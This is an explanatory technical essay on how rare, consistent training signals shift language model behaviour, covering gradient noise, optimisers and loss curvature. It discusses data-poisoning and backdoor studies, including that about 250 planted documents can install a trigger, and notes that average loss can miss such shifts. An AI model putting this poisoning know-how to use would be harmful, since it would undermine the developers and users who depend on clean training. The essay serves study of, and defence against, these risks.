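# How rare but consistent training signals shape what a model learns to do

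## What counts as a rare but consistent training signal

A large language model is a program that estimates how likely each word or fragment of a word (a *token*) is to come next in a text. It writes an answer by repeating that estimate. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the *parameters*, which developers set by training the program on examples. Very few of those examples bear on any one behaviour. For example, trillions of tokens of web pages, code and books may include only a handful of texts about how an assistant should respond when someone wants to hide a mistake.

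A *rare signal* is a part of the training data or reward that seldom appears but favours the same behaviour each time. Even a tiny signal can change what a model does. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made models of up to 13 billion parameters write gibberish after a chosen phrase by planting 250 documents in their training text. Other rare signals have no visible effect, and the difference depends partly on how training works and partly on what one means by "small".

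### How training changes a model

Training needs a measure of error, the *loss*. For text prediction, the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, added up over the tokens:

loss = − Σ log p(correct token | everything before it)

Surprising tokens add much more to the loss than expected ones. A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, while one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

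The *gradient* of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Moving the parameters against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the data at once would cost too much, so the training software draws a small selection of examples, a *batch*, averages their gradients and adjusts the parameters once. That adjustment is an *optimiser step*, and in its simplest form it reads:

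new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient of the batch

The learning rate sets the size of each update. Common optimisers such as AdamW also rescale the change to each parameter, using a running record of earlier gradients. With or without this rescaling, an example affects the model only through the batches that contain it, where its gradient is averaged with those of the other examples.

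Developers apply this procedure in stages. *Pretraining* teaches the model to predict the next token on a huge and varied body of text, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). *Midtraining* has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically smaller than pretraining and larger than post-training, that mixes more specialised data, such as code and mathematics, into general text.

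Post-training then turns a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce written demonstrations of good answers, under the same loss as before. *Preference training* uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has chosen one over the other. Developers can fit a separate reward model to those choices and train the assistant to score well on it, or train the assistant directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. In *reinforcement learning* more generally, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. For mathematics and code, the scorer can be a program that checks the result or runs tests.

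A rare signal is harder to define in reinforcement learning, because the model supplies the examples. Rewards can't strengthen a behaviour the model never tries. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which presents a family of language models published with their complete training data and procedure, describes a common version in which the model answers each prompt several times. Each answer counts for its own reward minus the group's average. When every answer earns the same reward, that difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, so the training software discards the group. A prompt about deception that the model always handles honestly would therefore have no effect at this stage, however many copies the developers included.

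### Three measures of "small"

A hypothetical fine-tuning set contains 1,000,000 conversations. In 400 of them, an employee asks whether to tell an auditor about an error. The assistant recommends telling the auditor in 380 of these and keeping quiet in the other 20. The remaining conversations are about cooking, homework, software and other unrelated topics.

The *count*, meaning the absolute number of examples that carry the rare signal, is 380. The *overall share*, those examples as a fraction of all training data, is 0.038%. The *within-context share* is the fraction that shows the behaviour among examples of one recognisable kind of situation, here a question about an auditor, and it stands at 95%. One and the same signal is thus a few hundred examples, almost nothing, or nearly everything. The three measures also move independently, as some changes to the invented set make plain:

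| Change to the training set | Count | Overall share | Within-context share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 0.038% | 95% |
| Add 1,000,000 conversations on other subjects | 380 | 0.019% | 95% |
| Add 360 auditor conversations that recommend keeping quiet | 380 | 0.038% | 50% |
| Collect ten times as much of everything | 3,800 | 0.038% | 95% |

*Consistency* is the degree to which the examples favour the same behaviour. Adding the 360 opposing conversations eliminates it but barely changes the signal's share of the whole training set, so that share can be a poor description of the signal. Experimenters vary the *dose*, the amount of the rare signal in training, and may state it as a count or a share.

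A signal's share of the training data depends on whether it is measured in conversations or tokens. If the auditor conversations are three times as long as the average, their share of tokens is about three times their share of conversations. The count also depends on how many times the data is repeated. Ettinger and colleagues went through their fine-tuning data twice, and on that schedule the 380 conversations would enter the batches 760 times.

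A deeper problem with the within-context share is that someone must decide what the context is. If it is all conversations about work, of which there might be 20,000, the auditor advice makes up 1.9%. A person would probably choose the narrower category. But the trained network may not distinguish situations the same way, and it may respond to a feature that a person would overlook, such as a name or the layout of the prompt.

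### Dispositions, triggers and what it means to dominate

The outcome of interest is a *disposition*, a model's stable tendency to act in a certain way across many prompts. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use the related word *propensity* for systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours, and they distinguish it from capability. More capability helps with a task, or at least does no harm, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, an extremely risk-averse adviser fails in some situations and a reckless one fails in others.

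Asking a model about itself is not enough to measure a disposition, because its description of its own character may not match the advice it gives. For this reason, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned items from psychological questionnaires into about 2,300 realistic requests for advice, each with two opposed courses of action, and sampled 20 answers per request from every model. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, disputing that the profiles researchers draw from such questionnaires mostly reflect stable traits of the models. A disposition is therefore best read as the rate of a named behaviour over a stated range of prompts, without assuming an inner character behind it.

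A *trigger* is a feature of the prompt that switches on a learned behaviour, and a *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. Much of the experimental work on rare signals concerns *poisoning*, in which someone plants examples in the training data to produce a behaviour that the developers do not want. The other training examples are *clean data*. A planted example need not display the behaviour it is meant to teach. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) counts an example as poisoned if it pairs the trigger with a response from a source chosen to induce the behaviour, even when the response looks innocent.

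Saying that a rare signal "dominates" could mean three different things. The behaviour may appear everywhere, so that after the 380 auditor conversations the assistant also recommends being candid with spouses, customers and tax offices. It may appear only in its own context, so that the model reliably favours telling auditors and is otherwise unchanged. Or the training may shift probabilities slightly, for instance by lowering the rate at which the assistant recommends silence from 6% to 5%.

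Different tests detect these outcomes. A test made only of auditor questions cannot distinguish a general change from a context-bound one. Souly and colleagues test with the trigger, without it, and with a similar but distinct string, which gives some idea of how wide the context is. Detecting a slight shift takes a large number of answers. In 20 answers to one question, a drop from 6% to 5% lowers the expected number of bad answers from 1.2 to 1.0, which is too small a difference to notice. Over a million such questions, answered once each, the same drop means 10,000 fewer bad answers.

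### Drowned or left alone

There are two opposite expectations about a signal that forms a minute share of the data, and both look reasonable.

One view is that the rest of the data overwhelms a rare signal. With batches of 100, about 96% of the batches drawn from the invented set would contain no auditor conversation telling the employee to own up. When one does appear, its gradient is usually averaged with 99 others. The model then trains for many steps on other material, any of which may disturb what it has just learned. Researchers who study data poisoning long worked from a similar assumption. Anthropic explains in its account of the 250-document experiment that earlier studies of pretraining typically assumed an attacker controls a *percentage* of the training data. On that assumption, larger models would be safer simply because they train on more text. A common rule of thumb is to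 use about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so an attacker who needs 0.1% of the text must plant 12 million tokens for a model of 600 million parameters and 260 million tokens for one of 13 billion.

On the rival view, the effect depends on the number of relevant examples and on any examples that contradict them, and a large amount of unrelated text is harmless. Training on recipes and homework changes the parameters for other purposes, and the side effects on the auditor answer should vary in direction and roughly cancel. The gradients from the 380 relevant examples all push toward the same answer, so their effects add up. In further support of this view, Souly and colleagues mention that larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data they train on.

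One way to test between dilution and accumulation is to keep the 380 conversations and double the rest of the training data. The behaviour should weaken if dilution is the better account and stay about as strong if accumulation is. Replacing clean examples with poisoned ones in a training set of fixed size is less informative, because the number and share of poisoned examples rise together and either could explain the result. Contradictory examples do not distinguish the two accounts either, because they should weaken the signal under both.

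Much depends on whether the other data is as neutral as it looks. Conversations in which the assistant helps people keep trade secrets or plan surprise parties have nothing to do with auditors, but they may still make the model more likely to advise keeping quiet. Only measurement can show whether data that looks neutral to a person is also neutral in the gradients. Clarke and colleagues test a third possibility beyond the two expectations, that clean data can make a rare signal stronger.

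### Why this matters for safety

Episodes about deception, human oversight or the refusal of dangerous requests are a small part of what a model trains on. *Olmo 3* gives unusually exact counts. In the fine-tuning data for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, 89,642 of 2,268,468 prompts, about 4%, are in the safety category. In the preference stage, the share is 11,881 of 200,000, about 6%. The final reinforcement learning stage uses 104,869 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and has no safety category. The model is taught its own identity with 290 prompts.

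Even these shares overstate how much of the data addresses some risks, such as AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used a related public mixture with 150,000 safety examples among 2.15 million conversations. They point out that its safety data deals largely with misuse, such as toxic content and dangerous capabilities, whereas their own concern was deception and power-seeking.

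Rare signals also enter by accident. Pretraining text includes novels about murderous computers and technical papers about how AI systems might deceive their makers. Tice and colleagues ask whether such material shapes the *alignment prior*, their term for the distribution of good and bad behaviours from which a pretrained model draws when a prompt casts it in a particular role. Ettinger and colleagues found a simpler case when they inspected 57,819 samples of chat data intended for reinforcement learning. Because of users' role-play, a few fictional characters appeared very often. One appeared 1,284 times, while all but six appeared 60 times or fewer. The developers capped each character at ten instances, which they could do because the names were easy to search for. A faint tendency to flatter or conceal is not.

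Both possibilities have drawbacks for developers. If a small share of the training data has little effect, accidental contamination is mostly harmless, but a modest safety programme may achieve little. If the effects of consistent examples accumulate, a few thousand good examples or a few hundred bad ones may be enough to change what the model does.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

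Researchers can isolate a mechanism by writing down the gradients or by training a small network on artificial data. Because they control every competing influence, they can say exactly why a rare pattern survives or disappears. But these setups differ from real systems, whose data does not come in neatly separable patterns.

Poisoning studies use actual language models and a known number of poisoned examples, so they are the most direct test of whether a signal's effect depends on the number of examples or their share of the data. But researchers choose the behaviours partly because they are easy to measure, and a signal tied to a strange phrase found nowhere else in the data has unusually little interference from other examples. Fine-tuning on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples tests behaviour closer to what worries developers, and can show whether a narrow lesson spreads. However,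 the harmful examples are often a sizeable fraction of a small dataset, so the results are weaker evidence about tiny fractions of a large one.

In some experiments, researchers add a little safety data to find out whether developers can use the effect on purpose. If the test questions resemble the added data, the results can't show whether the model has learned a broad disposition or a habit confined to familiar questions.

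Some evidence comes from tracing a released model's habits back to part of its training. This is the only evidence from full-scale systems that have gone through every training stage. Investigators usually start with the habit and then look for a cause. They can easily find a plausible source in the data, but confirming it is hard unless the developer removes that source, retrains the model and finds that the habit is gone.

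## How a small consistent gradient adds up against large noise

Whether a rare signal accumulates or is obscured by other data depends partly on arithmetic. Consider only the direction in parameter space along which a small move makes the behaviour the signal teaches more likely. Suppose a fraction p of N optimiser steps includes an example of the rare signal, and each of those steps pushes the model a distance g along this direction. Every step also adds noise, which is accidental movement caused by the other examples in the batch. This noise averages zero over many steps and has a standard deviation of σ per step. The learning rate scales the push and the noise equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

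### Push against noise

The pushes all point the same way, so they add up to pNg. The noise partly cancels. Squaring the sum of N random movements gives N squared terms, each averaging σ², plus products of movements from different steps, which average zero if the steps are independent. The total noise is therefore typically about σ√N. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents by reinforcement learning, includes the same proof for all of a model's parameters at once.

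total push = pNg

typical total noise = σ√N

the two are equal when N = (σ / pg)²

With g = 1, σ = 10 and p = 0.01, the noise in a single step is ten times the size of a push, and 99 steps in 100 contain no push at all. The push still catches up after a million steps:

| Steps | Total push | Typical total noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

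When the accumulated signal only equals the typical size of the accumulated noise, the model can still end up moved in the wrong direction. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 84% of training runs of a million steps would end with the model moved in the right direction, as would about 98% of runs of four million. Halving p, the frequency of the signal, quadruples the number of steps needed.

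The same two rates of growth apply to real networks, even though they don't move along a single line. A theorem in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) covers networks trained on small batches. Litman and Guo split each batch's gradient into its expected value and a random remainder, and track how both affect the model's answers to test examples. The part of the effect that reflects a real pattern in the data grows in proportion to training time, while the random part grows only with the square root of training time. Larger batches shrink the random part further. The theorem assumes that the noise is bounded.

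Noise much larger than the signal is normal in language-model training. It is usually measured by the *gradient noise scale*, which is the total variance of the gradients of individual examples divided by the squared length of the true average gradient. This equals the batch size at which the noise is as long as the average gradient. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, recorded it in more than 400 training runs, including language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters. In well-tuned language-model runs, it ended between about 500,000 and 1 million tokens. At the lower figure, a batch of 5,000 tokens would have noise ten times as long as the average gradient, the same ratio as in the example above. But this measure adds up the noise in every direction and compares it with the gradient of all the data. Along the one direction that matters for a disposition, both the noise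 and the push could be far smaller.

### A fixed number of examples

The calculation assumes that the rare signal's share of the training steps stays constant. If its count is fixed instead, at 250 of a million steps, the total push is 250 and the typical noise is 10,000. Quadrupling the clean data leaves the push at 250 but doubles the noise. By this calculation, enough clean data would make the effect of any fixed number of examples negligible. However, Souly and colleagues found that whether their backdoors worked depended on the number of planted documents, not the percentage.

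The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that every step adds noise in the relevant direction. If unrelated examples leave that direction unchanged, only the noise on the 250 steps that carry the signal counts, and its typical total is 10 × √250, or about 158. The total push of 250 is now larger than the noise. In general, the push from k such examples exceeds their typical noise once k is greater than (σ/g)², which is 100 with these numbers, however much other data there is.

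"Untouched" is a strict condition, however. For the total of the 250 pushes to exceed the accumulated noise over a million steps, the noise from each unrelated step must be below about 0.19, or 2% of the noise on a relevant step. Even at 0.1, the accumulated noise would equal that total after 3.75 million steps. So a near-constant count can describe the results over a wide range of training lengths, but not indefinitely.

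Parameters in a language model are also unlikely to stay strictly untouched. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) notes that examples share parameters, so an update on one inevitably affects others. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, measured how large these effects are along the direction that matters. They pretrained models on ordinary text and added an artificial task in which the model had to compare two tokens according to a hidden order. In the runs used for this measurement, they put 100 examples of the task together in every hundredth batch.

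They then measured the cosine similarity between the gradient that would improve the task and the gradient from all the other text in the batch, using the neurons most involved in the task. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the average was 0.00008, with a spread of 0.02, so the other text was nearly neutral, though individual batches still pushed the model slightly toward or away from the task. In a model with 20 million parameters, the average was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, and the other text constantly interfered with the task.

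The model also learned the task less well when Huang and colleagues delivered the same number and overall share of examples in larger but less frequent bunches. Between bunches, small models lost most of what they had learned. Simply adding up pushes leaves out this forgetting because it treats each push as permanent.

A consistent tilt in the unrelated data would threaten the signal more than noise does. If each of the other 999,750 steps moved the model an average of just 0.00025 in the wrong direction, together they would cancel the 250 pushes almost exactly. Nobody would notice that tilt in any single step of the original example, where the noise is 40,000 times larger. The tilt could also favour the behaviour, in which case the unrelated data would strengthen it.

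### Examples that contradict the signal

Some of the other data may show the opposite behaviour in the same context. The gradients from these examples consistently oppose the rare signal, so they add up rather than average out, and the loss function determines where the two balance.

Treat the assistant's advice in one context as a single choice between showing the behaviour and not showing it. Let q be the within-context share, and m the probability the model gives to the behaviour. The average loss over these examples is

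L(m) = −q log m − (1 − q) log(1 − m)

Its slope with respect to m is

−q/m + (1 − q)/(1 − m)

This is zero only when m = q, and the loss curves upward on both sides, so m = q is the minimum. The best predicted probability of the behaviour is therefore its share of the examples in that context. For the invented auditor conversations, that share is 95%, and adding the 360 opposing conversations would lower it to 50%.

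By the same formula, the size of each push depends on m, whereas the earlier model treated every push as equal for simplicity. Measured on the log-odds, log(m/(1 − m)), an example that shows the behaviour pushes up by 1 − m and a contrary example pushes down by m. At m = 6%, a supporting example pushes up by 0.94. At m = 95%, it pushes up by only 0.05, while a contrary example pushes down by 0.95. There are 19 supporting examples for every contrary one, so the pushes cancel at this point. If every example shows the behaviour, the pushes never cancel, but they weaken as m approaches 100%.

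Consistency also reduces the noise. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) analyses next-token prediction as fitting a separate distribution for each context. If a context always has the same continuation, random sampling of the data adds no noise to its target. If it has several possible continuations, each training example shows only one, and the model's estimates scatter around the correct values. The loss limits this scatter by pulling the estimates back, whereas in the simple push model the scatter grows indefinitely.

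A model can fit a context's distribution only if it can tell that context apart from others. In Zucchet and colleagues' simplified output layer, the score for each possible token is the stored answer for the current context plus interference from other contexts with overlapping internal representations. Their analysis assumes the network learns a context at a rate proportional to how often it appears. But frequency isn't the only factor, as the two language models they compared, with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, agreed closely on some rare contexts. In these cases, the models were copying from earlier in the same text, which doesn't require having seen the context before.

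These arguments suggest the hypothesis that the number of examples determines whether the model recognises the context as distinct, and the within-context share determines how strongly the behaviour appears there. The overall share would matter only indirectly, to the extent that unrelated data interferes. This is a simplification, because the optimiser rescales the gradients and a network may need some minimum exposure before it learns a pattern. The hypothesis could fail if, for example, a well-learned signal spreads far beyond its context or clean data from other contexts strengthens it. Contradictory examples might also fail to weaken the signal if the network can tell them apart by some incidental feature. An apparent single context with a 50% share would then be two contexts for the network, with shares of 100% and 0%.

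Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested share matching more directly. Small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched these frequencies would divide its probability equally between correct and wrong solutions. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total for every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. When the wrong answers followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. Most of the shortfall arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Among solutions of equal length, the correct one received between 46.7% and 49.3%.

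Other kinds of error shifted the balance. In the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, the correct solution received 59.0% against random mistakes and 55.6% against one consistent false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a derivation. In further experiments, on models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the result depended on how the wrong answer for each problem was chosen. If the model could learn the selection rule, the correct share fell from about 55% to about 43%. The within-context share is therefore a good first estimate, but it can be off by almost ten points. Krestnikov's attempts to explain the difference by how compactly an error can be described did not succeed. It is unclear whether the same holds for advice about auditors.

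The way a model is sampled can make a behaviour appear more often than its probability would suggest. If a model gives the behaviour a probability of 51% and always returns its most probable answer, it shows the behaviour every time. When several other answers split the remaining probability, the behaviour can be the most probable answer even below 50%.

Share matching also depends on the log loss. In reinforcement learning, suppose the model shows a behaviour with probability m, and the scorer rewards that behaviour with probability q and its alternative with probability 1 − q. The expected reward is qm + (1 − q)(1 − m), a straight line in m. If q is 60%, the expected reward is highest when the model shows the behaviour every time. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the earlier model, which keeps the model from reaching that extreme, but rewarding a behaviour even modestly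 more often than its alternative can still have a large effect.

### Why a behaviour can move while the loss barely does

Developers usually follow training through the average loss, which can miss changes of this kind. The reason is easiest to see in a model that has already settled at the lowest point of its loss on clean data. Along one direction, that loss looks like the bottom of a bowl. At a distance x from the lowest point, it has risen by ½hx², where the curvature h measures how steep the sides are. Now let a small fraction ε of the training data come from another source that adds a slope g in this direction. The model settles where the slopes cancel:

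hx + εg = 0, so x = −εg/h

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, prove the general version. With many parameters, g becomes the gradient of the added data at the clean optimum, and the curvature becomes a matrix H of second derivatives, the *Hessian*. For small ε,

parameter shift = −εH⁻¹g + smaller terms

The shift is proportional to ε, but the rise in clean loss is proportional to ε², because the bottom of a bowl is flat. In one direction the rise is ε²g²/(2h). Two directions with ε = 0.001 and g = 1 illustrate the difference, leaving out the sign of the shift:

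| Curvature h | Parameter shift | Rise in clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |

In the flatter direction, the model moves 100 times as far, but the loss rises by only 0.00005. The rate of a behaviour generally isn't at a minimum there, so it changes in proportion to the shift. If the log-odds of advising silence rise by 1 for every 0.1 that the model moves, then silence goes from 6% to about 15% of answers while the average loss barely changes.

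A direction can be flat because few clean examples bear on it. If only 1% of clean examples concern the context, and each contributes a curvature of 1 while the rest contribute nothing, the average curvature is 0.01. The shift then depends on the ratio of ε to the clean context's share, here 0.001 to 0.01, or one added example for every ten clean ones on the same subject. Extra recipes reduce both numbers equally and leave the shift unchanged, while more clean examples about auditors would shrink it. For small amounts of contamination, the formula therefore gives much the same prediction as the log-loss calculation, that the shift depends on the added examples' share within the context and not on their share of the whole dataset.

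The same expression underlies *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained model would change if one example had more or less weight. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) derives it by giving an example slightly more weight and tracking how the optimum moves. This avoids full retraining but relies on strong assumptions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that the method requires a unique optimum, and that elsewhere the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues. In the corresponding directions, the loss curves downward, so the model has no minimum to settle into. Halder and colleagues likewise require positive curvature in every direction. A backdoor trigger that never occurs in clean data may violate that condition, since no clean example pulls the model back.

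### Training that stops before it settles

Language models also stop training before they have settled in every direction. To describe the late part of a run, Halder and colleagues treat the loss as a bowl of fixed shape. After training time T, which is the learning rate added up over all the steps, a constant slope εg has moved the model by about

εg × (1 − e^(−hT)) / h

In a steep direction, the model settles quickly and the expression becomes εg/h, so the share ε determines the shift. In a very flat one, it becomes εgT, which at a constant learning rate is proportional to the number of added examples. One can see the difference by doubling the training time with clean data while keeping the same number of added examples. This halves ε and doubles T:

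| Curvature h | Shift with ε = 0.001, T = 10 | Shift with ε = 0.0005, T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.0091 |

The extra clean data halves the shift in the steep direction but reduces it by only 5% in the flat one. The same training run can therefore dilute a signal in some directions while the signal accumulates in others. Most behaviours presumably depend on several directions.

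Halder and colleagues pretrained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters with varying amounts of contamination from chat exchanges where the assistant replied with random characters or in French. They measured each model's *perplexity* (the exponential of the average loss per token) on clean text and compared it with that of a clean model at the same point in training. The increase in perplexity followed a non-integer power of ε, rather than ε² as the formula implies, and the exponent changed with model size and training time.

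If the exponent is below 2, contamination does more damage than the formula predicts when ε is small enough. Reducing the contamination to a tenth reduces the damage to a hundredth with an exponent of 2, but only to about a thirtieth with an exponent of, say, 1.5.

They propose that language models have many nearly flat directions in the loss, and that contamination moves the parameters furthest along these directions, reaching more of them as training continues. They measured the curvature of one model with 168 million parameters and found a spectrum consistent with this. They present this as a plausible mechanism and acknowledge that several of its assumptions lack experimental support.

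A regression model that can be solved exactly shows a similar divide between count and share. Each example affects only one parameter. When every parameter has plenty of clean examples, they dilute the contamination. When each has only a handful, a single contaminated example can overwhelm them, and ε determines only how many parameters this happens to. In one setting of the model, cutting ε 100-fold cuts the damage 100-fold when clean data is plentiful, but only 10-fold when it is scarce.

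None of these measurements tests a model's dispositions. Halder and colleagues deliberately measured general language quality rather than whether the planted behaviour appeared, and they contaminated a larger share of the data than backdoor studies do. A model that had started advising employees to deceive auditors could have almost the same perplexity on clean text as one that had not.

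## What theory and small experiments say about learning rare patterns

The calculations so far assume that the optimiser applies the gradient from each rare example unchanged, and they mostly ignore limits on how much a model can store. Researchers have examined both simplifications using problems small enough to control completely, such as invented biographies, arithmetic with planted mistakes and pictures with wrong labels. Their results differ on whether the number of rare examples or their share of the training data matters more, partly because the experiments train models on very different tasks.

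### How the optimiser treats rare patterns

By Zipf's law, the k-th most common word appears with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so each rare word is a tiny part of a text, but rare words together make up much of it. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each covered about a tenth of the data. Plain gradient descent, the simplest kind of optimiser, made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, made progress on all of them.

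To check that unequal frequencies were the cause, Kunstner and colleagues added them to a task that normally lacks them. The MNIST dataset has ten classes of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 training images each. They added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying existing images and drawing a barcode in the corner, so the original and new classes each made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new half, while Adam learned from both. Every step used the whole dataset, so random sampling of batches didn't cause the difference.

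A simplified version of the problem explains the slowness. Give each class its own parameter and weight its loss by its frequency π. After t steps of gradient descent with learning rate α, the distance left to the best value is

remaining distance = (1 − απ)^t × starting distance

The most common class limits the learning rate α, because training on that class can become unstable if α exceeds 1/π, where π is the class's share of the data. If that share is 10%, α can be about 10, and the model learns the class in one step. At the same learning rate, the model closes only 0.1% of the remaining distance per step for a class with 0.01% of the data, so it needs about 700 steps to get halfway.

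Adam largely removes this dependence by dividing each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient:

change = learning rate × recent average gradient / √(recent average squared gradient)

Suppose a pattern produces a gradient of size g once in 100 steps, and its parameters receive no other gradient. The average squared gradient is g²/100, and its square root is g/10. When the pattern appears, Adam divides g by g/10 and moves the parameters by about ten times the learning rate. A pattern present in every step moves its parameters by one learning rate each time. The rare pattern's total movement is therefore about a tenth of the common pattern's, even though it appears only a hundredth as often.

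This advantage has a ceiling, because Adam's record of squared gradients fades. A setting called β₂ fixes the length of this memory at about 1/(1 − β₂) steps, which is 1,000 steps for β₂ = 0.999 and 20 for β₂ = 0.95. Leaving out Adam's averaging of the gradient itself, the movement per appearance, in multiples of the learning rate, is:

| How often the pattern appears | Memory of 1,000 steps | Memory of 20 steps |
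|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1 | 1 |
| Once in 100 steps | 9.8 | 4.5 |
| Once in 10,000 steps | 31.6 | 4.5 |

Once the gaps between appearances are much longer than the memory, the boost stops growing, and the total movement is again proportional to the number of appearances.

The calculation also fails when other data produces gradients in the same parameters. In the earlier example, the signal gave a push of 1 once every hundred steps, and the noise had a size of 10 at every step. The root of the average squared gradient is about 10 with or without the signal, so Adam shrinks the push and the noise by the same factor and doesn't strengthen the rare signal relative to the noise.

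Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* for a model that stores many facts in one matrix. They replace Adam with *sign descent*, which moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. Sign descent can learn common and rare facts evenly if different facts occupy separate entries of the matrix, but it can learn some facts much less well than others if they overlap. In a simulation where a fifth of the facts received four fifths of the data, sign descent with overlapping facts was about as unbalanced as gradient descent. Muon, a newer optimiser that equalises the size of a matrix's update across its independent directions, learned the facts evenly whether or not they overlapped.

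Wang and colleagues found the same ranking when they trained a 160-million-parameter language model on biographies of more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The model learned the people who appeared often with all three optimisers. On those who appeared rarely, gradient descent did worst, Adam did better and Muon did best.

Adam can even work against a rare pattern, as Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, demonstrates for individual tokens. Each step in which a token is absent lowers its predicted probability a little, and each appearance raises it a lot. Under gradient descent, these changes balance when the prediction matches the token's true frequency. Adam's divisor, however, is largest right after an appearance and shrinks during the gap that follows, so the optimiser holds back the large upward step and magnifies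 the small downward ones. For evenly spaced appearances and no averaging of the gradient, Kar derives the balance point:

predicted probability / true frequency ≈ κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

κ is the gap between appearances divided by the length of the memory. The token gets 77% of its true frequency at κ = 1, 22% at κ = 5, and 3% at κ = 10. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the upward and downward steps equally.

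When a token appears at random intervals, the bias at large κ is worse than the formula predicts. A small language model trained on artificial data typically predicted rare tokens at about 7% of their true frequency when Adam's β₂ was 0.95, compared with about 94% when it was 0.999. A token found only in the 380 auditor conversations would appear in about one batch in 27. With β₂ = 0.95, κ is then about 1.3, and the formula implies that the model would predict the token at about 70% of its true frequency. Kar expects the effect mainly in fine-tuning and other training with small batches, because pretraining batches contain millions of tokens and all but the rarest appear often enough. A high β₂ can also slow training, since *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* (Kim, 2026) shows that one rare, large gradient can then stay in the divisor for many steps.

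Later work has also complicated the explanation for Adam's overall advantage. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) supports the original account with a simple model that predicts each token from the one before. Under Zipf's law, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach an accurate solution grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size, while the number sign descent needs grows with its square root. For common vocabulary sizes, sign descent needs a hundred times fewer steps. But when rare words make up less of the text than under Zipf's law, sign descent can scale worse than gradient descent.

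But rare words explain only part of Adam's advantage over gradient descent. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) found that well-tuned gradient descent with momentum performs similarly to Adam when batches are small. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam--SGD Gap* (2026) reports that Adam still does better on genetic sequences, which have a small vocabulary with nearly equal frequencies. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026), limiting occasional oversized updates let gradient descent use a much larger learning rate and come close to Adam's performance. That fits the simplified problem above, where the most common class limits the learning rate for all the others.

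The amount a model learns from each rare example can therefore vary by a large factor depending on the optimiser. This effect is most reliable for patterns that have their own parameters, such as a rare word in the output layer.

### A threshold in the mixture

The clearest evidence that a pattern's share of the training data matters comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer in varied sentences. They mixed these with ordinary web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence exactly.

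Recall stayed near zero until biographies made up a large enough share of the training text, then rose. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens recalled almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, and improved steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million people to learn stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. When the share was fixed and the model size varied, recall again stayed near zero up to a critical size, then climbed quickly above 60%.

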